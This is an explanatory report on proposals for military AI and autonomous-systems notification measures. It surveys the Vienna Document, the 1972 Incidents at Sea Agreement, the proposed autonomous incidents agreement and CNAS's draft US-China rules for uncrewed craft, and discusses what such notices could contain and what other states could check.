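# Proposals to notify exercises and deployments of military AI and autonomous systems

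## What a military notification contains and where the practice comes from

A military notification is a message from one government to others, usually sent some weeks ahead, about an exercise, a troop movement or a weapons test that they might otherwise mistake for the start of an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a version for the high seas in 1972, and European states have exchanged such messages since 1975. Since about 2020, researchers, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and several groups of states have suggested similar messages for military AI and autonomous systems. Military AI here means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, and autonomous systems are machines that carry out some tasks without human direction at each step.

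Notification is meant to keep a state from misreading what a neighbour's forces are doing. A country might see a group of uncrewed aircraft take off on the far side of its border and turn towards it. This could be an exercise, a navigation software fault or an attack, and for the first few minutes all three look much the same from the ground. With no pilot aboard to answer a radio call, there may be no one to ask. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for UNIDIR, contrasts a planning error, which need not raise tensions, with a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment, which may have much graver consequences. Even a drone that works properly could cause alarm. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a state sending an AI-navigated drone to gather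 intelligence along its own border. Miotto suggests that the neighbours may care less about whether the software works than about why the drone is there and whether it signals a change in military posture.

### The kinds of confidence-building measure

Notification is one of several confidence-building measures (CBMs), steps that states take, usually voluntarily, to reduce mistrust and the risk of unintended war. European security documents call them "confidence- and security-building measures". *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's longer follow-up to the framing paper of the same title, uses the standard UN definition of CBMs as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust between countries. CBMs do not settle the underlying dispute, and most do not change either side's arsenal.

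Prior notification means telling other states about a particular activity a set time before it begins. In an information exchange, states regularly share data on their forces, budgets, doctrine or policy, whether or not any activity is about to happen. One example is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly set up in 1991. Each year, governments voluntarily report how many major weapons in seven categories, from battle tanks to warships and missiles, they exported and imported in the previous year. They may also include figures for their own holdings.

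Observation means that foreign officers watch an exercise in person. States send an incident notice to explain an accident, a malfunction or a loss of control. A constraint goes further than any of these because it limits what a state may do. For instance, the European rules of 1986 banned exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless the organisers had announced them a year ahead.

Proposals for AI often group these measures under the word "transparency", although they reveal different things. The 2013 report of a UN expert group on outer space, which Puscas summarises in the framing paper, divided CBMs into those that deal with capabilities and those that deal with behaviour. A yearly arms return belongs to the first group and a notice of an exercise to the second, so a neighbour that knows what weapons a state has may still be badly surprised by what the state does next.

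### Five parts of a notification

Any notification duty, old or new, has five parts:

- The trigger is the event that makes a notice due. Often it is a threshold, meaning a size or type of activity above which the duty applies.
- The lead time is how long before the activity the notice must arrive.
- The content is what the sender has to disclose.
- The recipient may be one rival, every member of an agreement, or the public at large.
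- The means of checking are the ways in which the recipient can find out whether the notice is true.

If a text doesn't specify what triggers a notification or how far in advance it must be sent, a government can endorse it and never send one. Many documents on military AI specify neither.

### The Vienna Document

The fullest working example is the Vienna Document, an agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) on military information, notification, observation and inspection. The OSCE's members include the United States, Canada, Russia and the countries of Central Asia. The agreement is politically binding, meaning that governments have promised to follow it, but it is not a treaty. The current edition, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, entered into force on 1 December 2011, after members had failed for eleven years to agree on how to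 modernise it.

Its main trigger for notification is the number of troops or heavy weapons involved. An exercise of land forces under a single command is notifiable once it involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers. For amphibious landings and parachute drops, the threshold falls to 3,000 troops. The notice covers aircraft only when they take part in a land exercise and the organisers expect at least 200 sorties. An air exercise with no land formation does not require notice. States that rarely exercise on a large scale could therefore have gone years without sending a notice. To address this, the OSCE members later decided that a state with no notifiable activity in a calendar year would give notice of one major exercise below the threshold.

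Notice is due 42 days in advance. The only exception is for exercises that commanders order without telling their troops beforehand, for which notice is not due until the troops start to move.

The notice is a written form sent to all the other participating states. It goes back to an earlier agreement, whose text appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. The sender gives the exercise's name, general purpose, level of command, and start and end dates, and lists the states taking part. The form also gives the numbers of troops from each state, divisions by type, tanks, anti-tank missile launchers, artillery, helicopters by category and planned aircraft sorties, along with the purpose of the air missions. Under the Stockholm rules, the host country must give notice even if none of its own soldiers take part,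 so an ally's manoeuvres cannot go unreported because each government expected the other to report them.

Other members may send inspectors, whom the host cannot refuse until it has received its yearly quota of three inspections. The host must also invite observers to larger exercises. The threshold is 13,000 troops, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012), a press release about a resolution to lower the notification thresholds.

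*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) describes two other Vienna Document procedures, which cover unannounced events and are closer to the case of the drones at the border. Under the first, a state worried by unusual and unscheduled military activity outside normal peacetime locations can ask for an explanation. The other side has 48 hours to reply, and the state that asked may then call for a meeting within another 48 hours. The second is an incident notice. Each member names a point of contact for hazardous military incidents, and a state whose forces are involved in one should quickly share what it knows. Raynova points out that the first procedure works only after the fact. It can also take four days, which is a long time if the aircraft are already in the air.

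These rules took fifteen years to negotiate. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states made a political commitment to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. On Soviet territory this applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders, and no state had a right to inspect. When talks on stronger measures opened in Stockholm in 1984, NATO members asked for 45 days' notice, lower thresholds and on-site inspection. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations, and according to the U.S. Department of State this disagreement dominated the first eighteen months. The breakthrough came in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspection. The Stockholm Document of that September set the notice period at 42 days and the threshold at 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, extended the area to the Urals and did not allow states to refuse inspection.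 A further round, from March 1989 to November 1990, produced the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1990 of the negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990), which built on the Stockholm measures and added a yearly exchange of military information. Later editions lowered the troop threshold to 9,000.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is much more limited and responded to a more immediate concern. In the late 1960s, the two navies' ships were colliding and their aircraft were making threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the US Navy Secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Most of it restricts how the two navies behave. For example, ships must keep clear of the other side's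 formations, and crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the notice provision covers any planned action that might "represent a danger to navigation or to aircraft in flight" and requires, as a rule, three to five days' notice. The requirement depends on the danger, although Puscas describes it as notification of naval exercises. A single missile test over open water therefore requires notice, while a fleet manoeuvre of any size does not if it endangers no one.

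The warnings contain even less information. They take the form of Notices to Airmen and Mariners, which announce areas to avoid but need not identify the hazard, as the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* explains. They go out by established radio broadcasts to anyone nearby at sea or in the air, including the rival navy. Instead of inspections, the agreement provides a separate channel for reporting collisions and other mishaps. The US Navy informs the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet Navy informs the American attaché in Moscow. The two sides also meet every year to review how the agreement is working. The model spread, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that concluded agreements with Moscow on preventing incidents.

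A warning that does not identify the hazard protects shipping well enough, but it does little to reassure a government watching for a nuclear strike. In 1988 the two powers therefore added a separate agreement on long-range ballistic missiles. Each launch of such a missile requires at least 24 hours' notice, sent through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. The agreement still leaves room for secrecy, so a notice can identify a coming launch while revealing fairly little about the forces behind it. For a submarine launch, the sender need only specify a body of water or about a quarter of an ocean, and each side decides how large an impact area to declare.

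### Why AI is an awkward thing to notify

All these agreements cover things people can count or mark on a map, such as soldiers, tanks, a closed stretch of sea or the place where a missile will land, but AI is hard to count or locate in this way.

One difficulty is that AI is a general-purpose technology. In the framing paper, Puscas lists military uses ranging from logistics, readiness assessment and mission planning to battlefield data processing, navigation and target identification. Read literally, a duty to notify "the use of military AI" would cover software that schedules supply trucks. A narrower duty would need a threshold, but there is no obvious unit for setting one, as there is for land exercises, where the threshold is 9,000 troops. The consequences of a fault can also range from equipment being sent to the wrong unit to an air defence battery firing at an object that was never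 a threat.

Counting vehicles also misses much of what a neighbouring state would want to know, because that information lies in software. A remotely piloted aircraft and one that navigates autonomously can look identical from outside, and a software update may turn the first into the second without any change to the hardware. An inspector can check the number of tanks against the notification form but can't tell by looking how autonomous a machine is.

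Miotto doubts that states will agree to open up their software, though that would be the direct answer. A government that admitted the limits or biases of its military AI would show rivals where its forces are weak. Miotto cites research on cyber operations, which found that states from different political camps are unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises for much the same reason. Even a government with nothing to hide might not be able to prove much, because it is uncertain whether anyone can test these systems well enough to confirm that they behave as intended.

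The lead time is also hard to apply to software. Notice of 42 days suits a division, which takes time to assemble, and others can see it assembling. New software can reach a whole fleet much faster, and the commander of an exercise may not know that far ahead which version the aircraft will run.

Finally, a notification reports an intention. When a government announces that a division will exercise in a certain area until Friday, its neighbours can have some confidence in the notice because the division follows its officers' orders. An autonomous system may do something its operators did not plan, which would make an honest notice wrong. The neighbour that received the notice then has to judge whether the sender lied or the system failed, and only a further message after the event can help it do so.

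## The proposed autonomous incidents agreement and later plans for reporting accidents

In January 2021, the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested adapting the 1972 naval agreement to machines that act without human direction, chiefly aircraft and vessels. Horowitz teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, and Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In *AI and International Stability*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, they called their proposal an "international autonomous incidents agreement". They presented it as a preliminary idea for others to examine and did not advocate it outright.

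A few months earlier, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) had argued in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states cannot be certain how a new weapon changes the unwritten rules of warfare until they have combat experience with it. They thought talks that borrow from Cold War practice could help governments learn this sooner, but warned that the old measures would probably fail today unless governments adapted them.

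Horowitz and Scharre worry most about rival forces meeting in a disputed area. A captain with orders to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" can work out what they mean when a foreign patrol boat comes too close. An autonomous vessel of the kind they envisioned in 2021 would follow its programming, even in a situation its programmers never imagined. If it lost its radio link, its government might be unable to call it back. The other side could not tell whether the vessel had done what its commanders wanted. Uncrewed craft had already caused friction by then. China seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, and Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance aircraft in June 2019.

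The agreement would set rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet another country's forces. States would also share information about autonomous systems they might deploy in disputed areas, and their militaries would have a way to consult when questions came up, possibly including a hotline for incidents in progress. Horowitz and Scharre don't think the agreement has to be legally binding, or even as formal as the 1972 one, but they want it in writing so everyone knows what to expect. Ideally the rules would be self-enforcing, like the ban on refusing to take prisoners, which armies have reason to follow because breaking it gives the enemy a reason to fight to the death.

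Only the clause on deployments amounts to advance notice. It covers possible deployments in disputed areas, but Horowitz and Scharre do not say how autonomous a craft must be to count, how far ahead the notice is due or what it must contain. Their passage on military-to-military talks gives some idea of the content. A state that sends an autonomous vehicle into a contested area could explain what behaviour to expect, and the other side could ask questions. They see advantages in a private channel, because governments have less need to look tough there than in public, but they admit that such talks are hardest when they are most needed.

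### What the naval precedents offer

Horowitz and Scharre borrow limits on dangerous manoeuvres, communication between navies and regular consultations from the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their deployment clause goes further than that agreement, which requires notice only of dangerous actions. The clause could require notice of a single unarmed drone simply because of where it was going. A government that claims a right to sail there without permission may well see giving such notice as a concession.

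Their other model is maritime prize law, the rules on attacking and capturing ships in wartime, which European states developed most fully between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. Warships and privateers (private ships licensed by a government to attack enemy shipping) largely had to act on their own at sea. Under prize law, their captains knew in advance which ships they could attack, what markings to look for, when they could use force and how to provide for crews' safety. An autonomous vessel without a radio link is in a similar position because nobody can send it new orders.

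This is a good argument for settling the rules beforehand, but a weaker one for expecting a machine to apply them well, because prize law relied on captains to judge each case. Horowitz and Scharre similarly note that navies already let ships' commanders decide when to fire back in self-defence, but that a human still makes that decision.

Even keeping a safe distance takes judgement. *US and China should learn from the Cold War* (Zhou, 2021) points out that the right distance depends on visibility, how easily a vessel can manoeuvre and what the other vessel seems about to do. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), therefore wants regular joint training in seamanship. Programmers would have to turn that seamanship into software for an autonomous vessel, perhaps as a fixed number of metres, and both navies would have to agree on the number.

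### Watching what a machine does

Rules of conduct are attractive mainly because other states can check whether a drone follows them. Anyone close enough can see what the drone does, even if its software is hidden. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect rivals to be able to judge compliance, depending on how the negotiators write the rules.

That condition matters. If a rule required drones to stay 500 metres away from foreign warships, a ship's radar would record any breach, and the two navies could compare tracks afterwards. A rule that drones may not fire first is much harder to check. A drone can obey it in a hundred quiet encounters and then break it after a software update or in a situation its designers didn't foresee. Neighbouring states mostly want to know what the drone will do in a crisis, and its behaviour in calm conditions is poor evidence of that.

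Observers also need to know which craft are autonomous. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) discusses the example of a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, which described the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon in use in a real conflict. The description was controversial among specialists, who could not easily tell how much of the drone's behaviour came from the machine and how much from its operators. Negotiators could reduce this problem by writing rules for uncrewed craft in general, as the analyst Tom Shugart does in his draft rules for the United States and China.

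Horowitz and Scharre themselves give a counterexample from the First World War. A submarine that obeyed prize law had to surface, which exposed it to attack. Submarines were also very good at sinking ships. Governments had tried to regulate them early in the century, but they did not adapt the rules to the new vessel, and the temptation to break those rules was so strong that unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

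Those violations were easy to see, since ships were being sunk without warning, but the rule still collapsed because obeying it had become too great a disadvantage. Being able to see a breach helps only while both sides still want to keep the rule. A rule that an autonomous aircraft must identify itself, or must not fire until fired upon, could fail in the same way if obeying it in wartime mostly gets the aircraft destroyed. The submarine case does not rule out a peacetime agreement, and Horowitz and Scharre see observable rules as particularly useful in peacetime and in crises short of war, when keeping one's distance sacrifices little.

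### Markings, closed areas and public declarations

A state could mark its autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal to show others how much the machines decide for themselves. Pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. But the other pilot can see those missiles, and nobody can check a system's software by looking at its markings. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that marking would work only if states had strong reasons to tell the truth and few reasons to lie.

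Markings would also have to show a system's level of autonomy, which is difficult for a drone that switches between modes. Accidents have happened because operators misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing, and a foreign crew would know far less about those systems. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal others trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no clear signal.

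Governments could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarised zones, airliner routes, places where territorial claims overlap and other countries' exclusive economic zones (waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast, where the coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources). But accidents are most likely to escalate in disputed areas, where staying out could look like giving up a claim or a right of navigation. Closed areas are therefore most promising where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have military arrangements for managing it, which is not the case in some of the places that need them most.

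If no agreement is possible, a government could announce how its autonomous systems will behave. It might declare that its autonomous ships will return fire if attacked. Horowitz and Scharre think the result could be stable if every state did the same and none programmed its systems to shoot first. They compare this to announcing that you will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. The comparison holds as long as everyone mainly wants to avoid a crash.

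Some declarations would not be credible. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a government that claims to have built a system that would start a war automatically and that no leader could stop. The return-fire rule also depends on the machine correctly recognising that it is under attack, so a faulty sensor could cause the machine to fire first. A neighbour would learn the rule from any such declaration, but not when or where the machines will appear.

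### Reporting accidents

Later authors have written less about rules of conduct and more about what states should report after something goes wrong. An early example is the proceedings of a 2023 workshop, in which Shoker and colleagues cite the autonomous incidents agreement in support of sharing incident reports. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted the workshop, which was about foundation models. These are large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many tasks.

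Participants suggested a database of international security incidents that such models had caused. Public databases of AI incidents already existed, but in 2023 they relied mostly on journalism. Participants also discussed an international body like the computer emergency response teams that deal with cyberattacks. They did not settle which behaviour would count as an incident, or why anyone would report one. Armed forces are reluctant to reveal weaknesses, so they would have even less reason than AI companies to report incidents.

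Shoker and colleagues also suggested system cards, which set out what a model is for, where it fails and how it performed in tests. Outsiders could consult a card after an accident to understand what the system had done. They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the contents, and that rival states might have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

The workshop also considered hotlines, which could help a government find out who or what was responsible for an alarming event, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the PLA refused a call from the US Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report that some researchers explained the refusal by saying that the PLA saw transparency as a disadvantage and as a way of making brazen behaviour seem normal. Another pointed to Chinese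 officers' fear of being blamed for a mistake or of being the one to pass the message up. A hotline for AI incidents would meet the same reluctance, perhaps more, because an officer may not know at first whether the machine made a mistake.

Branka Marijan, a military technology researcher in Canada, comes closer to proposing that states have a duty to notify each other. In *Trust by Design?*, a brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), Marijan (2025) suggests that "affected states" should inform others through a secure channel when an AI-related mishap has consequences across a border. The phrase "affected states" leaves it unclear who has to send the message. If a drone crosses a border by mistake, the neighbouring state is affected, but only the drone's owner can find out what went wrong.

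Marijan also suggests notices that do not depend on an accident. States could tell others about major tests or deployments of certain autonomous systems, though she doesn't define "major". Governments in the Middle East could notify their neighbours when they deploy AI-enabled surveillance along a border. She would also like an international registry, to which governments would report every year on AI in their armed forces, including incidents and near-misses. Yearly reports could help experts spot patterns in accidents, but they would arrive too late to reassure a neighbour immediately after one.

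Similar ideas come from the United Service Institution of India, a military research body in New Delhi. Anand and Nagaich (2026), a retired general and a colonel, separate measures about capabilities from measures about behaviour, as the UN's space experts did in 2013. They consider it utopian to expect hostile states to declare what their AI can really do, but think measures about behaviour are a definite possibility.

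Some of their recommendations fit badly with this view. They want states to disclose breakthroughs that could lead to autonomous warfare, which would reveal capabilities. They also want states to share their rules of engagement and after-action reviews, which a military that hides its capabilities is unlikely to do. Their proposals for AI incident hotlines and named contacts for technical, policy and diplomatic questions would be much easier for states to accept.

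Qi Haotian of Peking University gives the fullest description of an actual message in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), which proposes a minimal template that the United States and China could fill in quickly during an AI-linked incident. Qi wants the two sides to use the channel to establish whether an anomaly is real, whether it is spreading and whether someone has faked it, rather than to settle blame. That seems sensible, because a government that expects an argument about fault has a reason to delay its message. However, Qi's examples of what to include suit a cyber incident better than a stray aircraft, because they leave out where the aircraft is, whether it is armed and whether its operators can still call it back.

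| Proposal | What a state would report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Possible deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas; answers to questions about incidents | The other side's military, perhaps by hotline | Open for deployments; in real time for incidents if there is a hotline |
| Shoker and colleagues | Security incidents involving foundation models, with "incident" still undefined | A shared database, or a body that coordinates reports | Open |
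| Marijan, notices | AI mishaps with cross-border effects; major tests and deployments | Other states, with a secure channel for mishaps | Open |
| Marijan, registry | Military AI policies and systems, incidents and near-misses | An international registry, perhaps under the UN | Every year |
| Anand and Nagaich | AI incidents, after-action reviews and breakthroughs that could cause escalation | Other states, with hotlines and named contacts for incidents | Open |
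| Qi | Time window, affected sector, confidence about who or what was responsible, signs of spoofing, steps to contain the problem | The United States or China, through a dedicated channel | "Promptly", with no deadline |

Apart from the yearly registry, none of these plans has a fixed deadline. The Vienna Document's procedure for hazardous incidents is hardly stricter, since it calls only for information to flow quickly. If a drone crossed a border, a government could describe its message as prompt whether it sent it within ten minutes, when it might stop the neighbour from shooting the drone down, or the next morning, when it could only explain what had happened.

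### How governments have responded

The clearest sign of interest from a major military came before the proposal, on 3 February 2020, when Zhou published an opinion article in the *New York Times* while still a PLA officer. Horowitz and Scharre, who cite the article as a hopeful sign, say that Zhou called for confidence-building measures between the United States and China, including on military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as an example. China Focus' *China and the US* (2020) noted that a serving officer could not have published the article without permission, and inferred that it informally reflected the thinking of China's military leaders. Zhou's biography also lists a post as director of the defence ministry's Centre for Security Cooperation. The idea therefore probably had some sympathy in Beijing, though permission to publish an article falls far short of an offer to negotiate.

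Zhou's account of US–China military talks helps explain why an agreement would be difficult. For more than two decades, American officers wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could avoid dangerous encounters, and Chinese officers replied that the encounters in Chinese waters should stop. A reply to Zhou's 2020 article in *The Diplomat*, which China Focus summarised, took the American side and defended the patrols as necessary to uphold international law. Rules for autonomous craft in the South China Sea would face the same disagreement.

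Zhou mentions one encouraging precedent for notices about software. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to warn each other of cyber exercises through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they also use to give notice of missile launches. Zhou is less specific about AI, suggesting only that China and the United States lead in building norms and reducing the risks from AI-enabled military systems.

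Zhou later repeated the call for an agreement like that of 1972. Chan reported in *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?* that a former US defence official who had managed military relations with China was sceptical and thought the level of tension undermined the historical comparison.

The United States and China already have several arrangements of this kind, including a 1998 maritime consultation agreement and 2014 rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, adds in *Cooperative Competition Is Possible Between China and the U.S* (2020) that they have formal mechanisms to notify each other of major military activities. Yet Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that naval and air incidents continued, and an essay on China-US Focus describes the high-level hotlines as ineffective in crises. The two sides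 could send AI notices through these channels, but a new agreement would not by itself make either side use them.

No government appears to have taken up the autonomous incidents agreement. Horowitz served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, and two years after leaving the Pentagon he still described it as something states could negotiate. Qi, writing in June 2026, likewise treats a US–China channel for AI incidents as an idea to explore. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. This is the most prominent understanding between the two governments on military AI, but it is a statement of principle and does not oblige either side to notify the other.

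Horowitz's emphasis has also changed. In 2021 the case for an agreement relied heavily on rules that other states could check by watching how a machine behaved. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) mainly describes a forum for sharing information about AI-enabled autonomous systems, especially those in the field, and warns that a system's level of autonomy is "not directly observable". Horowitz says the agreement would work best in peacetime, when governments that accept the risk of accidents might have reason to notify their adversaries, and credits the 1972 agreement with only mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict.

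The chief concern in the 2026 article is how much a state would have to reveal. Information that reassures a rival might also expose what a system can do, or help the rival make its own AI more reliable and therefore more effective. Horowitz expects the United States to be especially cautious because of its competition with China. Horowitz thinks the easiest measures may be ones that share safety technology or good practice without improving anyone's capabilities, but concedes that it is still unclear how this would work technically.

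## Draft rules for uncrewed aircraft and vessels between the United States and China

In 2023 CNAS returned to the autonomous incidents agreement with a $100,000 grant from a charity that wanted to know whether such an agreement was feasible, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. The main result was CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), in which Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, drafted rules for uncrewed craft that the United States and China could add to their existing agreements. Most of these rules govern encounters between the two countries' craft. A few involve telling the other side something in advance, but none of the main measures obliges a government to announce a drone deployment.

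The rules cover both remotely piloted and autonomous craft, since a foreign crew cannot tell them apart. The distinction may also disappear during a conflict, because many remotely piloted drones will probably be able to switch to autonomous operation if an enemy jams their control link.

In March 2023, a Russian fighter over the Black Sea dumped fuel near an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone crashed. Shugart points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the pilot's conduct would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the Reaper had had a crew.

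### What the existing agreements cover

The United States and China already have rules for crewed ships and aircraft. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, their officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which navies of the western Pacific adopted in 2014, covers signals, radio calls and safe conduct when ships meet by chance. In November 2014 their defence ministries signed two memoranda, one on encounters and one on notifying each other of major military activities. Officials wanted results before a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that month, according to The National Interest's *MOUs*.

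The memorandum on encounters, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), relies heavily on older texts. Its preamble refers to the 1998 agreement, CUES and the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Its definition of a military vessel comes from CUES and Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 29 requires a warship to have a crew under military discipline, so the memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed vessels.

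Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine a laser at the other side's personnel, but Shugart finds nothing in it about blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. Neither side may board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but a vessel outside the memorandum's definition of a military vessel may not have that protection. This question arose in practice in 2016, when China seized an American underwater drone. The radio rules depend on someone listening on the usual frequencies. A 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft is ambiguous about how to avoid colliding with an uncrewed one.

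The multinational rules have similar gaps. CUES mentions uncrewed aircraft but does not count uncrewed vessels as warships. Some maritime rules require a lookout on duty at all times, which an uncrewed vessel by definition cannot have, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization was planning voluntary guidance for autonomous ships in 2025 and a mandatory version in 2028.

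The other 2014 memorandum contains much weaker commitments than its title suggests, and the Indo-Pacific has no other agreement on advance notice. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) has two annexes. Under one, the two sides brief each other on defence white papers, strategy documents and important speeches, before or at the same time as publication "when appropriate". Under the other, they invite each other to observe exercises, and the host should send invitations at least eight weeks ahead.

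The memorandum's eight-week notice period is longer than the Vienna Document's 42 days, but it applies only to invitations, which neither side has to send. The annexes do not require a host that invites nobody to announce the exercise. The memorandum sets no threshold for a "major" activity and has no form for listing troops, ships or dates. Participation is voluntary, and either side can end the arrangement by writing to the other. Each side promises not to pass on the contents of a notification without written permission, so a Chinese notice to the United States would not automatically reach the Philippines or Japan.

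The notification memorandum does not mention uncrewed or autonomous systems. It does allow new annexes if both sides agree, and an annex on deployments of uncrewed craft would fit its structure well. The two ministries could use their existing yearly meeting to compare the notices they had exchanged. However, Shugart singles out three other agreements for updating: the memorandum on encounters, its 2015 supplement and CUES. This helps explain why the draft rules provide for so little advance notice.

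### Three steps towards an agreement

Shugart proposes that the United States start by declaring unilaterally that its uncrewed vessels and aircraft will follow the two encounter agreements with China and CUES, as its crewed ones do. The declaration would include a right to suspend the new commitments at any time. Allies and partners that have signed up to CUES would announce that their uncrewed vessels and aircraft will follow it too. The CNAS report names nine candidates, including Japan, Australia, the Philippines and Indonesia.

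Shugart told Breaking Defense that the US "likely isn't giving away much" with the declaration, because it would probably program its uncrewed vehicles to behave this way anyway. The declaration would therefore change what Chinese captains expect more than what American drones do, but it could still prevent a collision if the captains believe it. Shugart hopes that early adoption would also set the terms of the debate and put pressure on China, but concedes that moving first may make Beijing more suspicious.

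The declaration is a public promise to follow encounter rules and gives no notice of deployments. The ban on nuclear weapons, the areas closed to armed drones and the signal for loss of control come later in the plan.

Next, the two governments would use their existing maritime talks to negotiate small amendments clarifying that the agreements cover uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Both would also state that they will follow current international guidance as far as practicable until the revised maritime and aviation rules are ready. Either government could suspend the amendments. Like the previous step, this one would regulate only encounters, but China would now have accepted the same rules.

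The last step is a fuller agreement with new obligations. Where feasible, each side would provide working radio frequencies so that a ship's crew could communicate with a nearby uncrewed vessel. Neither side would blind the other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or interfere with its control and communication systems. Uncrewed aircraft would have to fly in a way that minimises hazards to others.

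If an uncrewed craft had "gone rogue", meaning its operators had lost effective control, its owner would send the other side an incident notice. This may be the most valuable message in the plan, because a captain who knows that an approaching vessel is out of control can move away and wait. Without the notice, the captain could mistake the approach for an attack.

The two sides would also define types of area where uncrewed craft could operate only if unarmed. This restriction is narrower than the off-limits areas that Horowitz and Scharre had considered, because unarmed surveillance drones could still enter. Shugart does not expect the two countries to agree on permanent zones, but either or both militaries could announce zones in a crisis or when tensions rise. These announcements are the draft's closest equivalent to notice of a deployment, but they would identify areas where armed drones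 will be absent, and the draft states no lead time for them.

Finally, neither side would carry, deploy or use nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or undersea vessels. One expert whom Shugart interviewed warned that this might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether particular ships, submarines or aircraft have nuclear weapons aboard. Under the CNAS plan, either government could exempt its uncrewed systems from every measure except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it needed.

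That exemption makes the agreement easier to sign, because navies would keep a freedom they might need in wartime. But a captain who meets a foreign drone would first have to know whether the rules were in force that day. A government would have to declare the exemption, but the plan's summary of the measure gives no minimum warning period, so the rules could lapse just before an encounter.

### What the other side could check

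What each side can see largely shaped the rules. Shugart argues that when two governments distrust each other, a promise that nobody can check creates suspicion of cheating, whether or not anyone has cheated. The CNAS report therefore separates facts about uncrewed systems that other states can probably verify from those they probably cannot.

Other states can check position and movement, at least for craft that sensors can detect. They can also check markings, lights and routine behaviour around other ships. They can compare broadcasts, including ship and aircraft identification signals, with radar. On some craft, they can see whether there are weapons and of what type.

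The uncheckable facts include several that a neighbour would most like to know:

- whether a craft is operating autonomously or by remote control
- what its software or its operators will do in an emergency, for example whether it will fire if another ship comes too close
- how many uncrewed craft are in an area
- which state owns a craft, and whether the state or a contractor is running it
- whether it carries nuclear weapons
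- how its owner will react if someone damages, seizes or destroys it

Suppose a government announced that twelve autonomous vessels would patrol a stretch of sea from Monday to Friday and would not fire unless attacked. Its neighbours could watch the area on those days, but they could not confirm that the vessels were autonomous or would hold their fire. They also could not be sure there were only twelve, because uncrewed craft are often small and some are designed to be hard to detect.

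A notice that its recipient could check would give the area and dates, the markings and broadcasts to look for, and the speeds, heights or distances that the craft would keep. It would be quite different from the Vienna Document's form, which consists largely of numbers. Such a notice would help a ship's captain recognise an expected patrol, but it would do less to reassure a defence ministry that feared the patrol was preparation for an attack, because it would leave out the most worrying facts.

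A rival could try to discover a drone's programmed rules by provoking it and watching what it does. Shugart notes that a military may do this to gather intelligence. But this is a dangerous way to check whether a government is keeping its promise, and a government that expects it has another reason to keep its drones' instructions secret.

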